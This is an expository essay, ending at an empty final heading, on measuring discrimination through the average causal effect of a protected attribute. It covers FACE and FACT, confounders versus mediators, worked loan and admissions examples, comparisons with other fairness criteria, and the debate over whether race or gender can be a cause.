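# The average causal effect of a protected attribute as a measure of discrimination

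## Protected attributes, decisions and causal effects

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or gender, on the basis of which law or morality forbids discrimination. One way to measure discrimination is to estimate the attribute's average causal effect on a decision, which is how much more often people in a population would get a bad result if they all had the attribute than if none of them did. Statisticians developed the methods for estimating such effects to judge whether medicines and policies work. In the 2010s, computer scientists studying algorithmic fairness began using them to examine decisions about loans, jobs and arrests.

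Suppose a bank refuses loans to a larger share of its female applicants than of its male applicants. Do these refusals discriminate by gender? The invented figures below cover 2,000 applicants in two income bands.

| | Higher income | Refusals | Lower income | Refusals | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 700 | 140 (20%) | 300 | 180 (60%) | 320 (32%) |
| 1,000 women | 400 | 80 (20%) | 600 | 360 (60%) | 440 (44%) |

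The raw gap, the difference in outcome rates before any adjustment, is 12 percentage points. But within each income band the bank refuses men and women at the same rate, and the whole gap arises because more women than men have lower incomes. Someone who knew only the overall rates of 32% and 44% would have reason to look further, but could not tell whether the bank was marking women down or turning away people with lower incomes.

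Equal refusal rates also don't prove that a bank treats men and women equally. Suppose a second bank refuses 40% of its male applicants and 40% of its female applicants. Half of the men have higher incomes, and the bank refuses 20% of these men and 60% of the others. Among the women, 80% have higher incomes, and the bank refuses 35% of these women and 60% of the others. The overall rates match only because the women who apply there are better off than the men. A woman with a higher income is 1.75 times as likely to be refused as a man with a higher income.

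### Two outcomes for one person

The letter A stands for the protected attribute, with A = 1 for a woman and A = 0 for a man (most of this literature uses two values). Y is the outcome, here 1 if the bank refuses the loan and 0 if it lends. X stands for everything else in the file, such as income, education, repayment history and the amount requested.

In *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019) replace the question of whether a decision is discriminatory with whether A has a causal effect on it. They define this effect using the potential outcomes framework, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Each applicant has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the bank's decision if the applicant were a woman, and Y(0) is its decision if the applicant were a man. The effect of gender on that applicant is Y(1) − Y(0). It equals 1 if the bank would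 refuse the person as a woman and lend to the same person as a man, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 if gender makes no difference.

When the bank refuses a woman, we observe that her Y(1) is 1, but we can't observe her Y(0). If Y(0) is also 1, the bank would have refused her anyway; if it is 0, the bank refused her because of her gender. Collecting more information about her would not reveal Y(0), because she never applied as a man. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986.

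Averages are easier to reach than individual effects. The average causal effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everybody, and because the mean of a yes-or-no variable is simply the share of yeses, it reduces to a difference between two probabilities:

$$E[Y(1) - Y(0)] = P(Y(1)=1) - P(Y(0)=1)$$

Suppose we could see both potential outcomes for each of 100 applicants. Regardless of gender, the bank would refuse 30 and lend to 55. It would refuse another 12 only if they were women and the remaining 3 only if they were men. The bank would therefore refuse 42 if all 100 were women and 33 if all were men, so the average causal effect of being a woman on refusal is 9 percentage points.

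The raw gap is a different quantity:

$$P(Y=1 \mid A=1) - P(Y=1 \mid A=0)$$

where the vertical bar means "among those with". This formula compares women's outcomes as women with men's outcomes as men, and so compares two different sets of people, whereas the average causal effect compares one set of people with itself. The two agree when the groups are alike in everything else that bears on the decision. Medical researchers bring that about with a lottery that decides who gets the drug. Nobody can hold a lottery for gender, and Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, add that interventions on gender or race are hard even to conceptualise. A researcher therefore has to work from records, and needs an account of how the variables in X relate to A and to Y.

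### Confounders and mediators

Such an account is usually drawn as a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. A confounder is a variable with arrows to both the supposed cause and the outcome. A mediator is a variable that the supposed cause influences and that in turn influences the outcome.

Ho (2025), in *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, uses data on 3,013 respondents to the Health Survey for England to ask whether people who get the recommended amount of exercise have lower HbA1c, a blood marker for diabetes. Their average was 2.7 mmol/mol lower than that of other people. Age, sex and education plausibly influence both exercise and blood sugar, which makes them confounders, and when Ho compared people alike in all three, the difference shrank to 1.8. A more flexible version of the same adjustment gave 1.7, and adding obesity reduced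 it to 1.5. Adjusting for obesity is doubtful because, if exercise lowers HbA1c partly by lowering weight, obesity is a mediator and the adjustment removes part of the effect Ho wanted to measure. Ho generally advises adjusting for confounders but not for mediators when the aim is to estimate the total effect, meaning the effect along every causal path.

Education is a confounder in Ho's study because it influences how much people exercise. When A is gender, education is instead a mediator. Education does not influence whether someone is a woman, but gender can influence how long people study and what they study, and education then affects income and the bank's decision. The diagram has a chain from gender to education to refusal, and a separate arrow from gender to refusal for any influence that bypasses education. Khademi and colleagues make the broader point that other variables are unlikely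 to cause a person's race or gender.

The way people enter the data can still cause confounding. If a bank advertises to men everywhere but to women only in a poor district, the women in its data will have lower incomes on average, even though gender lowered nobody's income. Income then affects both how likely a person in the data is to be a woman and whether the bank refuses them, which makes it a confounder.

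Depending on this distinction, the average causal effect for the bank in the table could be zero or 12 points. In both cases below, the bank looks only at income and the numbers in the table are the same. In the advertising case, every applicant would have had the same income and received the same decision as a member of the other gender, so the average causal effect is zero and the 12-point gap comes from recruitment. In the second case, the bank advertises evenly, but women in the population earn less because employers pay them less. Had the same women been men, they would have had men's incomes, and the bank would have refused 32% of them instead of 44%. The average causal effect is then the full 12 points, all of it through income.

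Ho makes the corresponding point about adjustment. When an estimate shrinks after adjustment for a variable, that variable may be a confounder or a mediator, or it may have no causal role. Telling these apart requires subject knowledge, because data such as a set of applications do not record why the women in them earn less.

Even a researcher who is sure that a variable is a mediator still has to judge whether to adjust for it. Kilbertus and colleagues retell an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a dispute over admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men. The statistician Peter Bickel attributed the gap to women applying to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department, women did slightly better than men. Department is a mediator because gender influences the choice of department, which in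 turn influences the decision. Adjusting for it is reasonable if that route from gender to rejection is innocent, and whether it is innocent is a moral judgement. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable "resolving" when the analyst has accepted the attribute's influence on it as non-discriminatory.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of the attribute, as when a loan officer turns down a woman and lends to a man with the same file. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more and has no legitimate justification. A bank that refuses all applicants below an income threshold, and so refuses a larger share of women, could face a disparate impact claim, and the outcome would depend largely on whether it had a good business reason for the threshold.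 Ending disparate treatment does not end disparate impact, since the bank in the table treats men and women with the same income equally and still refuses 44% of women and 32% of men.

The second idea is under dispute in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has barred lenders from discriminating by sex since 1974. The US Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and in housing in 2015, but has never ruled on them in credit. For decades the regulation under the Act treated such claims as available. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, reversed this in April 2026 with *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Under the new text, a neutral criterion violates the Act only if the lender intends it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. Two civil-society groups sued over the change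 on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which is among the groups' lawyers.

### Why comparing rates was not enough

Most of the early work on fair algorithms compared rates across groups. The simplest criterion, demographic parity, requires the same approval rate in both groups, P(Y=1 | A=1) = P(Y=1 | A=0). A looser version, based on the four-fifths rule from disparate-impact law, requires the lower approval rate to be at least 80% of the higher. The bank in the table has approval rates of 56% and 68%, a ratio of 0.82, so it fails the first test and passes the second. The second bank passes both, although it treats well-off women less favorably than well-off men.

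Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. And if the groups repay at different rates, a lender that could predict repayment perfectly would violate it by approving exactly the applicants who would repay. Their alternative, equalized odds, requires the groups to have equal approval rates among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would not.

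Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, sort criteria of this kind into three families. The first compares decisions across groups, the second compares decisions among people with the same true outcome, and the third compares true outcomes among people who received the same decision. The families conflict, and a score generally cannot satisfy the last two together unless the groups have the same underlying rates of the outcome or the predictions are perfect. This conflict became widely known through the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

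All these criteria depend only on the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of attribute, score, decision and result occurs. Hardt and colleagues constructed two lenders that no such criterion can distinguish. Half of the applicants belong to a group coded +1, of whom 88% would repay, and half to a group coded −1, of whom 12% would. One lender profiles applicants by adding the group code to their financial record, so two people with the same record but different groups get scores two points apart. The other lender scores by wealth alone, so people of equal wealth get equal scores. Wealth differs between the groups and determines the chance of repayment. Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that, in each group, the scores have the same distribution under both lenders and each score carries the same chance of repayment (a score of 1 means 88% in either case). Even with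 complete data on group, score and repayment, an auditor would get the same result for both lenders from any measure computed from those data.

Even if the auditor knew the features, they could not determine which account of how the lender computed its scores is correct. If a data set contains the record, the group code and a wealth figure equal to their sum, both accounts fit it.

Kilbertus and colleagues turned the example into a theorem that no criterion of this type can in general determine whether the attribute influences the most accurate predictor along a path that bypasses the resolving variables. The two lenders' diagrams differ in ways that would normally show up in the data, and they don't here only because the numbers balance exactly. Statisticians often assume that such balances don't occur, which would avoid the theorem. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that they arise naturally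 when people design predictors, which seems right for a score that someone has tuned to be optimal.

If group membership comes first in both diagrams, its total effect on the score is about 3.5 points for both lenders, and only the route differs. An average causal effect that combines all routes would therefore not distinguish the lenders. It does distinguish the two versions of the bank in the table, where it is zero in one and 12 points in the other.

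Causal methods can establish more than comparisons of rates because researchers add assumptions about what influences what. Carey and Wu describe two frameworks for doing this, which they regard as logically equivalent. Pearl's structural causal models usually start from a complete diagram, which lets researchers study separate causal paths. The potential outcomes framework needs no diagram and focuses on the effect of one variable. Khademi and colleagues use potential outcomes and call a decision rule fair when the average effect of A is zero, either over the whole population or over the protected group alone. They must assume that X contains every confounder, which records alone can neither confirm nor rule out.

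## Fairness as a zero average causal effect

Khademi and colleagues state their two definitions for a decision function, which takes a person's recorded variables and protected attribute and returns an outcome. The function can be a trained model or any other rule. The attribute has two values, a and a′, and person i has one potential outcome for each. The function is "fair on average causal effect" (FACE) with respect to A if

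$$E[Y_i^{(a)} - Y_i^{(a')}] = 0$$

where the average covers everyone in the population. It is "fair on average causal effect on the treated" (FACT) if

$$E[Y_i^{(a)} - Y_i^{(a')} \mid A_i = a] = 0$$

where the average covers only people whose attribute has the value a. The word "treated" comes from medical trials. Here the treated are usually the members of the protected group.

Khademi and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a company's hiring data. To check FACE for gender, a researcher compares the share of all applicants the company would hire if they were all women with the share it would hire if they were all men. Nobody can observe either share. To check FACT for women, the researcher only has to estimate how many of the female applicants the company would have hired had they been men, because its records already show how many of them it hired. Carey and Wu match FACE to the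 total causal effect and FACT to the effect of treatment on the treated, both existing terms in statistics.

Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016) had already measured discrimination as a causal effect in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*. They used the propensity score, the probability that a person belongs to the protected group given the other recorded variables, to reweight everyone else to match the protected group. Their causal risk difference is the difference between the share of negative decisions in the protected group and the reweighted share among everyone else. It estimates the same kind of effect as FACT, but separately for the closest neighbors of each person in the data. They left it to the law or a court to decide how large a difference would count as evidence, whereas Khademi and colleagues test whether the effect is exactly zero.

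### A bank with two branches

In an invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans at a bank with two branches. Y is now 1 if the bank approves the loan, so a negative effect of being a woman means that being a woman lowers the chance of approval.

| | Branch 1 | Approved | Branch 2 | Approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 60 (30%) | 460 (46%) |
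| 1,000 women | 200 | 120 (60%) | 800 | 160 (20%) | 280 (28%) |

Suppose people apply at the branch nearest their home and gender has no influence on where they live. The bank happened to advertise mainly to men around branch 1 and mainly to women around branch 2. Branch is then a fixed background variable, so a woman who applied at branch 2 would also have applied there had she been a man. Suppose also that the men and women at each branch are alike in everything else that matters to the bank. We can then use the men's approval rate at a branch to infer how often the bank would have approved the women there had they been men, and vice versa.

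The raw gap is 28% − 46%, or −18 percentage points.

To find the average causal effect, we compare the approval rate if all 2,000 people were women with the rate if they were all men. Each branch has 1,000 applicants. If all were women, branch 1 would approve 60% and branch 2 would approve 20%, which is 40% overall. If all were men, the branches would approve 50% and 30%, which is also 40% overall. The average causal effect is therefore zero, and the bank satisfies FACE.

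To find the effect on women, we take only the 1,000 women, of whom the bank approved 280. If they had been men, it would have approved half of the 200 at branch 1 and 30% of the 800 at branch 2, which is 100 + 240 = 340. The effect on women is 28% − 34% = −6 points, so the bank fails FACT. Over the whole bank, the causal risk difference of Qureshi and colleagues is also 6 points, the difference between refusal rates of 72% and 66%.

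| Approval rate of | As women | As men | Effect of being a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 2,000 applicants | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| the 1,000 women | 28% | 34% | −6 points |
| the 1,000 men | 52% | 46% | +6 points |

The average causal effect is the mean of the effects on women and on men, with equal weights here because equal numbers applied.

All three numbers are correct. The raw gap of 18 points measures how unequally men and women received loans. A lawyer seeking compensation for the women who applied needs the effect on women, because it shows that the bank approved 60 fewer of them than it would have if they had been men. The average causal effect of zero means that, across the whole applicant pool, the bank would approve the same number of loans whether it treated everyone as a man or everyone as a woman.

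The raw gap and the effect on women differ by 12 points because most of the women applied at the branch that approves fewer people. The bank would have approved 34% of the women had they been men, but it approved 46% of the men. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) calls this part of the raw gap the spurious effect. In its hiring example, the spurious effect favors women, who would have had a 5/6 chance of a job had they been men, while the men had a 4/6 chance.

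The average causal effect also depends on who else applies. Suppose another 1,000 men apply at branch 1 and the bank approves half of them, as before. There are now 2,000 applicants at branch 1 and 1,000 at branch 2, so the average causal effect becomes (2,000 × 10 − 1,000 × 10) / 3,000, or about +3 points. By that measure the bank now favors women, although it treats women as before and the effect on them is still −6 points.

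FACE and FACT can therefore disagree about the same decisions. Khademi and colleagues report such a case in data on New York police stops in 2014. They found that being Black-Hispanic rather than White affected the chance of arrest over the whole population, but they could not rule out a zero effect on the Black-Hispanic men. The margins of error were wide enough that the two effects could be equal.

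These bank figures all assume that branch is a background variable. If gender influenced which branch people chose, branch would be a mediator and the total effect of gender would be the full −18 points. Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* that, in general, the average causal effect equals the raw gap when a variable like branch is a mediator, and is a weighted average of the gaps within its levels when it is a confounder.

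### How opposite effects cancel

At branch 2, the bank approved 160 of the 800 women and would have approved 240 of them if they had been men. It therefore refused at least 80 women because they were women. At branch 1, it approved 400 of the 800 men and would have approved 480 of them if they had been women, so it refused at least 80 men because they were men. In total, the bank refused at least 160 of the 2,000 applicants because of their gender, even though the average causal effect is zero.

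I say "at least" because the data don't show which people would have had a different result. If the bank would also have approved all 160 women approved at branch 2 as men, it refused exactly 80 women because of their gender. If it would have refused all 160 as men, the number is 240. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note that studying group effects requires no assumption about how one person's two potential outcomes are related, which nobody can observe, but that people commonly understand fairness as something owed to individuals.

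*Capuchin* (Salimi et al., 2019) gives a more extreme example of this cancellation. In a hypothetical college, department A admits 80% of its male and 20% of its female applicants, and department B does the reverse. The college admits 32% of men and 32% of women, so 80% of each gender must have applied to the department that mostly rejects them. If equal numbers of men and women apply and we treat department as fixed, as with the branches, the average causal effect is zero. Yet 68% of the women would have been admitted if they had been men, and 68% of the men would have been admitted if they had been women. Each group's admission rate is 36 percentage points lower than it would have been if its members were the other gender, so the college satisfies FACE but fails FACT for both groups.

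Something like this happens in real hiring. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies and randomly varied the applicants' apparent gender and race. On average, the companies were equally likely to contact men and women. But the gender gap in contact rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies, with gaps spread about evenly on both sides of zero. Apparel stores tended to favor women, and wholesalers of durable goods tended to favor men. Discrimination by any particular company was much harder to prove, and the economists could confidently name only one that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women.

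The same experiment suggests that cancellation is less of a problem for race. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average. The size of the penalty varied widely between companies, but the data were consistent with none of the 108 favoring Black names. When almost all the effects have the same sign, they can't cancel out, but the average still doesn't show how concentrated the penalty is in particular companies.

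An earlier paper, *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019), found that employers discriminated against women for some jobs and against men for others. It reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had sent eight applications to each of a set of Mexican job openings. Employers discriminated by gender for at least 28% of all the jobs, and against women for at least 9% of all the jobs.

In *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) point out that large positive and negative effects can offset each other in FACE. Ruggieri and colleagues call a related problem "Yule's effect", after a statistician who wrote in 1903 that independence in a whole population does not carry over to its parts.

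One remedy is to require a zero effect within every subgroup. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, define "causal parity" by the same equation as FACE, but for the attribute as a decision-maker perceives it at a particular time. Their stricter version, conditional causal parity, is

$$E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x] = 0 \text{ for every } x$$

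When X includes branch, the bank fails this condition by +10 points at branch 1 and −10 points at branch 2. Qureshi and colleagues instead grow a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the people with negative decisions into subgroups, to find the recorded characteristics that are associated with the largest causal risk differences.

Both methods work only if the data include the variable that separates the winners from the losers. In an example from Salimi and colleagues, a college admits applicants based on their gender and an unrecorded factor that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It admits only women when the factor is 1 and only men when it is 0. Every applicant would get the opposite decision if their gender were different, yet half of the men and half of the women get in. No breakdown of the recorded data would reveal an effect. The example is artificial, but a company would produce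 the same pattern if one hiring manager favored men, another favored women, and nobody recorded who read which application.

### Other definitions of fairness

Demographic parity means a raw gap of zero. The two-branch bank satisfies FACE but fails demographic parity by 18 points. The second bank in the earlier loan example satisfies demographic parity, because it refused 40% of men and 40% of women, but it was harsher on women with higher incomes. If equal numbers of men and women apply and income is a fixed background variable, being a woman raises the chance of refusal by nearly 10 points on average, so the bank fails FACE.

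These disagreements arise only because gender is associated with branch or income for reasons other than its effect on them. As Salimi and colleagues note, if a variable has no causes in the diagram, intervening on it gives the same result as comparing the people who have each value. So if nothing influences gender, and the way people enter the data is unrelated to it, the average causal effect equals the raw gap and FACE is the same condition as demographic parity. A researcher who treats the two as different therefore has to justify the claim that the data contain confounding.

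Equalized odds requires equal approval rates only among people who are alike in whether they would repay. A lender that approves exactly the people who would repay therefore satisfies it, as Hardt and colleagues intended for perfect predictors. But if 70% of men and 50% of women would repay, and the gap exists because employers pay women less, the lender fails FACE by 20 percentage points. Some of the women who were denied loans would have been paid more, repaid and been approved had they been men.

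Kusner, Loftus and colleagues argue in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) that a lender in this position should not base decisions on repayment at all if the difference arises because people are punished for things outside their control. This view demands much more of lenders than the one behind equalized odds, and anyone who applies FACE to total effects in practice takes a similar view.

FACE can also hold where equalized odds fails. Suppose half of the men and half of the women would repay, and the groups are otherwise alike. The lender reads the men's files carefully and approves the 500 out of 1,000 who would repay, but picks 500 of the 1,000 women by lottery. The approval rates are equal, and the average causal effect is zero both overall and among women. Yet about 250 women who would repay are refused loans that they would have received as men, and about 250 who would not repay get loans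 that they would have been refused as men. The objection that demographic parity allows careless selection in one group therefore also applies to FACE and FACT.

Counterfactual fairness requires, for every person with recorded variables x and attribute a, that the prediction have the same probability distribution as it would have had if that person's attribute had been a′. In symbols,

$$P(\hat{Y}(a)=y \mid A=a, X=x) = P(\hat{Y}(a')=y \mid A=a, X=x)$$

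for every y and a′. Ŷ(a) is the prediction that a person would get with attribute a, and the person's unobserved background characteristics do not change when we imagine a different attribute. The two-branch bank satisfies FACE but isn't counterfactually fair, because a woman at branch 2 has a 20% chance of a loan and would have had a 30% chance as a man.

The implication does hold in the other direction. If the two sides are equal for every kind of person, they are also equal on average over all the women and over all the men, so a counterfactually fair rule satisfies both FACT and FACE. But a researcher who compares people with the same recorded variables can still find a difference between the genders. Kusner and colleagues show this with an equation that we can turn into an example. Suppose a biased test gives women 5 points less than men of the same ability, and a university corrects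 for it by adding 5 points to women's scores. No applicant would get a different decision as the other gender. Among those who scored 70, however, the women have an ability of 75 and the men an ability of 70, so the university admits more of the women. The effect "at a score of 70" is therefore not zero, even though the average effect over the population is zero.

Kusner and colleagues call their definition individual-level, but it concerns probabilities for people who are alike in the data, and the college with the hidden factor satisfies it too. They also consider a stricter version, which the college would fail, requiring that a person's prediction be the same with either attribute with probability one. They prefer the original, partly because they find it more elegant and partly because it is unclear whether independent random noise in a decision is unfair.

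*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) defines path-specific fairness as requiring the effect of the attribute along impermissible causal paths to lie within chosen bounds, usually exactly zero. If employers pay women less, being a woman raises the chance of refusal by 12 points at the bank that looked only at income. The bank therefore fails FACE, but it meets the path-specific definition if an analyst accepts income as a legitimate basis for lending, because the whole effect passes through income.

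Cancellation can also occur between paths. Nabi and Shpitser show that the average causal effect is the sum of a direct effect and an indirect effect through mediators. Suppose women stay in education longer than they would have as men, which raises their approval rate by 8 points, and loan officers mark women down, which lowers it by 8 points. The average causal effect is zero, so the bank satisfies FACE, even though almost everyone would call the penalty discrimination. Because everyone in a group may face both effects, splitting the applicants by branch or region would not uncover the penalty.

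### The claimed equivalence

According to Khademi and colleagues, asking whether a decision discriminates on average is "equivalent", from a causal perspective, to asking whether A has a causal effect on Y. They then rephrase the causal question as how much Y would change, on average, if A changed.

Given the assumptions behind the estimate, a non-zero average causal effect shows that A made a difference to somebody, but a zero average does not show that A affected nobody, because effects on many people can cancel out. Khademi and colleagues accept part of this, and say that fairness to a group does not imply fairness to its individual members.

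American law offers some support for the causal reading. Nabi and Shpitser cite a 1996 decision in which a federal appeals court described the central question in an employment-discrimination case as whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, sex or age "and everything else had been the same". This test is counterfactual, but Nabi and Shpitser point out that the quoted condition makes it a test for a direct effect, since it compares a woman with a man who has the job characteristics that she has as a woman. The bank that looked only at income would pass this test and fail FACE. Khademi and colleagues also hold all other attributes fixed when they explain FACT in words, but their formula does not.

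Treating an estimate of FACE or FACT as a measure of discrimination requires several premises:

- **The potential outcomes are well defined.** There must be a definite answer to what the bank would have done if this applicant had been a man. Khademi and colleagues consider it trivial that the attribute comes in only one form. Rahmattalabi and Xiang think it needs checking, because a decision-maker may infer race from a name, a zip code or something else, and each may have its own effect.
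- **One person's attribute does not affect another person's outcome.** Rahmattalabi and Xiang describe a recruiter who has just interviewed three exceptional women and then judges the next woman more favorably, or favors the next man for balance. A bank with a fixed amount to lend violates this premise as well, since each loan leaves less for the others.
- **The researcher has adjusted for the right variables.** X must contain every confounder and, for a total effect, no mediators. Rahmattalabi and Xiang criticise Khademi and colleagues for not separating variables fixed before the decision-maker perceives the attribute from those that come after.
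- **The groups overlap.** If every woman in a hiring pool had a PhD and every man had only a master's degree, no method could separate the effect of gender from that of education.
- **The reported number measures what the definition describes.** FACE and FACT are differences between averages, but for yes-or-no outcomes Khademi and colleagues report odds ratios.
- **An effect is wrong if and only if it is not zero on average.** The bank with two branches already contradicts half of this premise. The other half, that every non-zero effect is discrimination, would condemn a lender for responding to incomes that other people made unequal.

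## Whether race or gender can be a cause

FACE and FACT both depend on a decision that never happened, such as the one a woman would have received from the bank as a man. Khademi and colleagues assume there is a fact about what this decision would have been, which some statisticians deny. If they are right, the average causal effect of gender is undefined, and a bank can neither satisfy nor violate FACE.

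Paul Holland objected in 1986 to treating race and gender as causes, using the slogan "no causation without manipulation". He held that something can be a cause only if it could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. Smoking meets this condition because we know what the experiment would look like, even though no ethics board would allow it. Race and gender don't meet it, because nobody can assign them to people the way a doctor assigns a drug. In *Causation and Race*, Holland (2003) concluded that researchers are mistaken to interpret the "race effects" in their regressions as causal.

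Marcellesi (2013), in *Is Race a Cause?*, sets out the argument in order to attack it:

1. Race is a necessary property of a person.
2. A person of one race therefore could not have been of another.
3. So no claim about what would have happened to someone "had they been of another race" can be true, except in the empty sense in which anything follows from an impossibility.
4. So the effect of race on a person, Y(1) − Y(0), is undefined.
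5. Every cause has a defined effect of this kind.

These premises imply that race is not a cause, and the same reasoning applies to gender. If the individual effects are undefined, so is their average. It would then be meaningless to say that the two-branch bank approved 60 fewer women than it would have if they had been men.

Holland still gave race a part in causal research, since researchers can ask whether something people control, such as the design of a test, affects Black and white test takers differently. Anyone who accepts this view can compute the numbers that Khademi and colleagues report, but has to read them as descriptions of how much more often one group gets the bad result than the other, among people alike in X.

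### Causes that nobody can manipulate

Marcellesi thinks that two of the premises are false. One is the last premise, that every cause has a defined effect on each individual. Holland himself thought that a pupil's results in primary school could not be a treatment in an experiment, yet those results plainly influence which secondary school the pupil goes to. So the potential outcomes framework can't handle some causes, and race could be one of them. This reply defends the idea that race is a cause, but it doesn't support FACE, which needs the framework.

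Holland also holds that race is a necessary property, but his only ground is that no experiment could change someone's race. Marcellesi replies that Y(0) requires only that the person could have had a different race, whether or not an experimenter could bring this about. Judea Pearl and his followers take a similar view. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) gives Pearl's example of the moon, whose gravity affects the tides although nobody can move it.

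Marcellesi also doubts that the experiment is impossible. Thirty days after conception, a research team could randomly assign genes to embryos and swap the embryos between mothers, so that each child's biology and upbringing were both determined at random. This would be immoral and is beyond present technology, but it would not violate logic or any law of nature. It would fail only if we define race by ancestry, since swapping an embryo does not change who its biological parents are.

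The embryo experiment may answer Holland, but it is a poor guide to discrimination. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, considers a job candidate whom an employer turned down last week. Someone who asks whether the employer discriminated against her does not want to know what would have happened if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race, because in that life she would probably never have applied for the job. Weinberger suggests that the trouble with variables like race is often that too many interventions are possible. An experimenter could change a person's appearance, how others see them, or whether they live in a society with racial disparities, and each of these experiments could have a different result.

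On this view, "if she had been a man" has several meanings, and the equation for FACE doesn't specify which one applies. The 12-point effect at the bank that looked only at income is the effect of changing the women's whole lives. Changing only the gender in their files would have had no effect.

### Three things to manipulate instead

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), the National Academies accepted that nobody can manipulate race directly or assign it at random, but still described the effect of discrimination as a difference between two outcomes. Researchers who accept both ideas have to find something else to manipulate.

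Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, treat the decision-maker's perception of a person's race or gender as the cause, instead of the race or gender itself. Nobody can change an applicant's gender, but a loan officer who read the file could have believed that the applicant was a man. A trained model has no beliefs, but researchers can change the names or attributes in its input.

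Defining the treatment as perceived race or gender also determines which variables a researcher may adjust for. The treatment happens when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race or gender. Schooling, income and criminal record come before that, so they are background variables, and adjusting for them removes no part of the effect. Greiner and Rubin illustrate this with studies of race in trial courts' death penalty decisions.

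They give up every effect that race or gender had before that moment, such as the lower pay that kept women from getting loans at that bank. Weinberger makes the same point with a diagram of hiring in which race affects the decision both directly and through qualifications. The beliefs of the person now hiring can explain the direct effect, but not why the candidate lacks qualifications that earlier discrimination denied her.

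Marcellesi adds two difficulties for the view that perceived race is the cause. When As earn 30% less than Bs on average across many employers, it is unclear whose perception is the cause. And if perceptions of race come only from skin color, an employer who acts on them will spare some As and penalise some Bs, which looks like discrimination by skin color rather than race. On this view, FACE becomes the causal parity of Rahmattalabi and Xiang, and a researcher needs to know what the decision-makers believed, which may differ from what applicants would report about themselves.

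Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, keep race itself as the object of study but treat it as a collection of elements, some of which, such as a name or a neighborhood, can change while the others stay fixed. They recommend studies that expose decision-makers to a racial cue and studies that measure the effect of an element that varies within a single racial group.

Suk and Lyu treat gender in a similar way. A mathematics question about basketball had the largest gap between the sexes of any question on the 1987 SAT, the American college admissions test, with about 27% more males than females answering it correctly. Suk and Lyu ask how a girl would have answered if she had had the exposure to sport that is typical of boys, rather than if she had been a boy. Their question has a clear meaning, and test writers can learn from the answer what to change.

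This method gives an effect for each element but none for race or gender as a whole, so a bank could satisfy FACE for names and violate it for neighborhoods. Weinberger objects that the bundle-of-sticks metaphor also leaves out how the sticks relate to the bundle. Experimenters who put invented names on job applications choose names from which an employer can infer the applicant's race, and calling a name part of race doesn't explain that choice.

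Weinberger proposes that such experiments manipulate a signal. There are three variables: the category C (race), a signal S that reliably tracks it (the name) and the outcome Y (a call from the employer). An ordinary intervention on S would cut it off from its causes, so the name would no longer carry information about race. The experimenter instead sets S to the value it would have had if C had been different.

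The best-known example is a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with stereotypically Black or white names. Résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks. The researchers took the names from birth records, surveyed people to see which race they associated with each one, and dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately Black names that respondents did not recognise as Black.

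The idea also covers studies in which researchers don't change a signal of race or gender. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial make-up of traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that police officers can't see a driver's race in the dark. A larger disparity by day would suggest that the officers used race when they could see it.

Weinberger thinks that race can be a social creation and still be more than its signals. The value people place on an authentic painting is also a social creation. To measure how much authenticity adds to the price, a researcher could not turn a forgery into an original, but could tell some buyers that an original was a forgery. If race is more than its signals, an employer who rejects a white applicant, wrongly believing them to be Black, may not have discriminated by race. Under Greiner and Rubin's account, it would be racial discrimination.

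Treating signals of race as the cause gives a definite meaning to the version of FACE in which the rest of the file stays the same. This version measures the effect of everything that tells the decision-maker a person's race, with qualifications unchanged. In recorded data, though, nobody has set the signals, so a researcher has to argue that the difference left after adjustment comes from them.

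### What "everything else" includes

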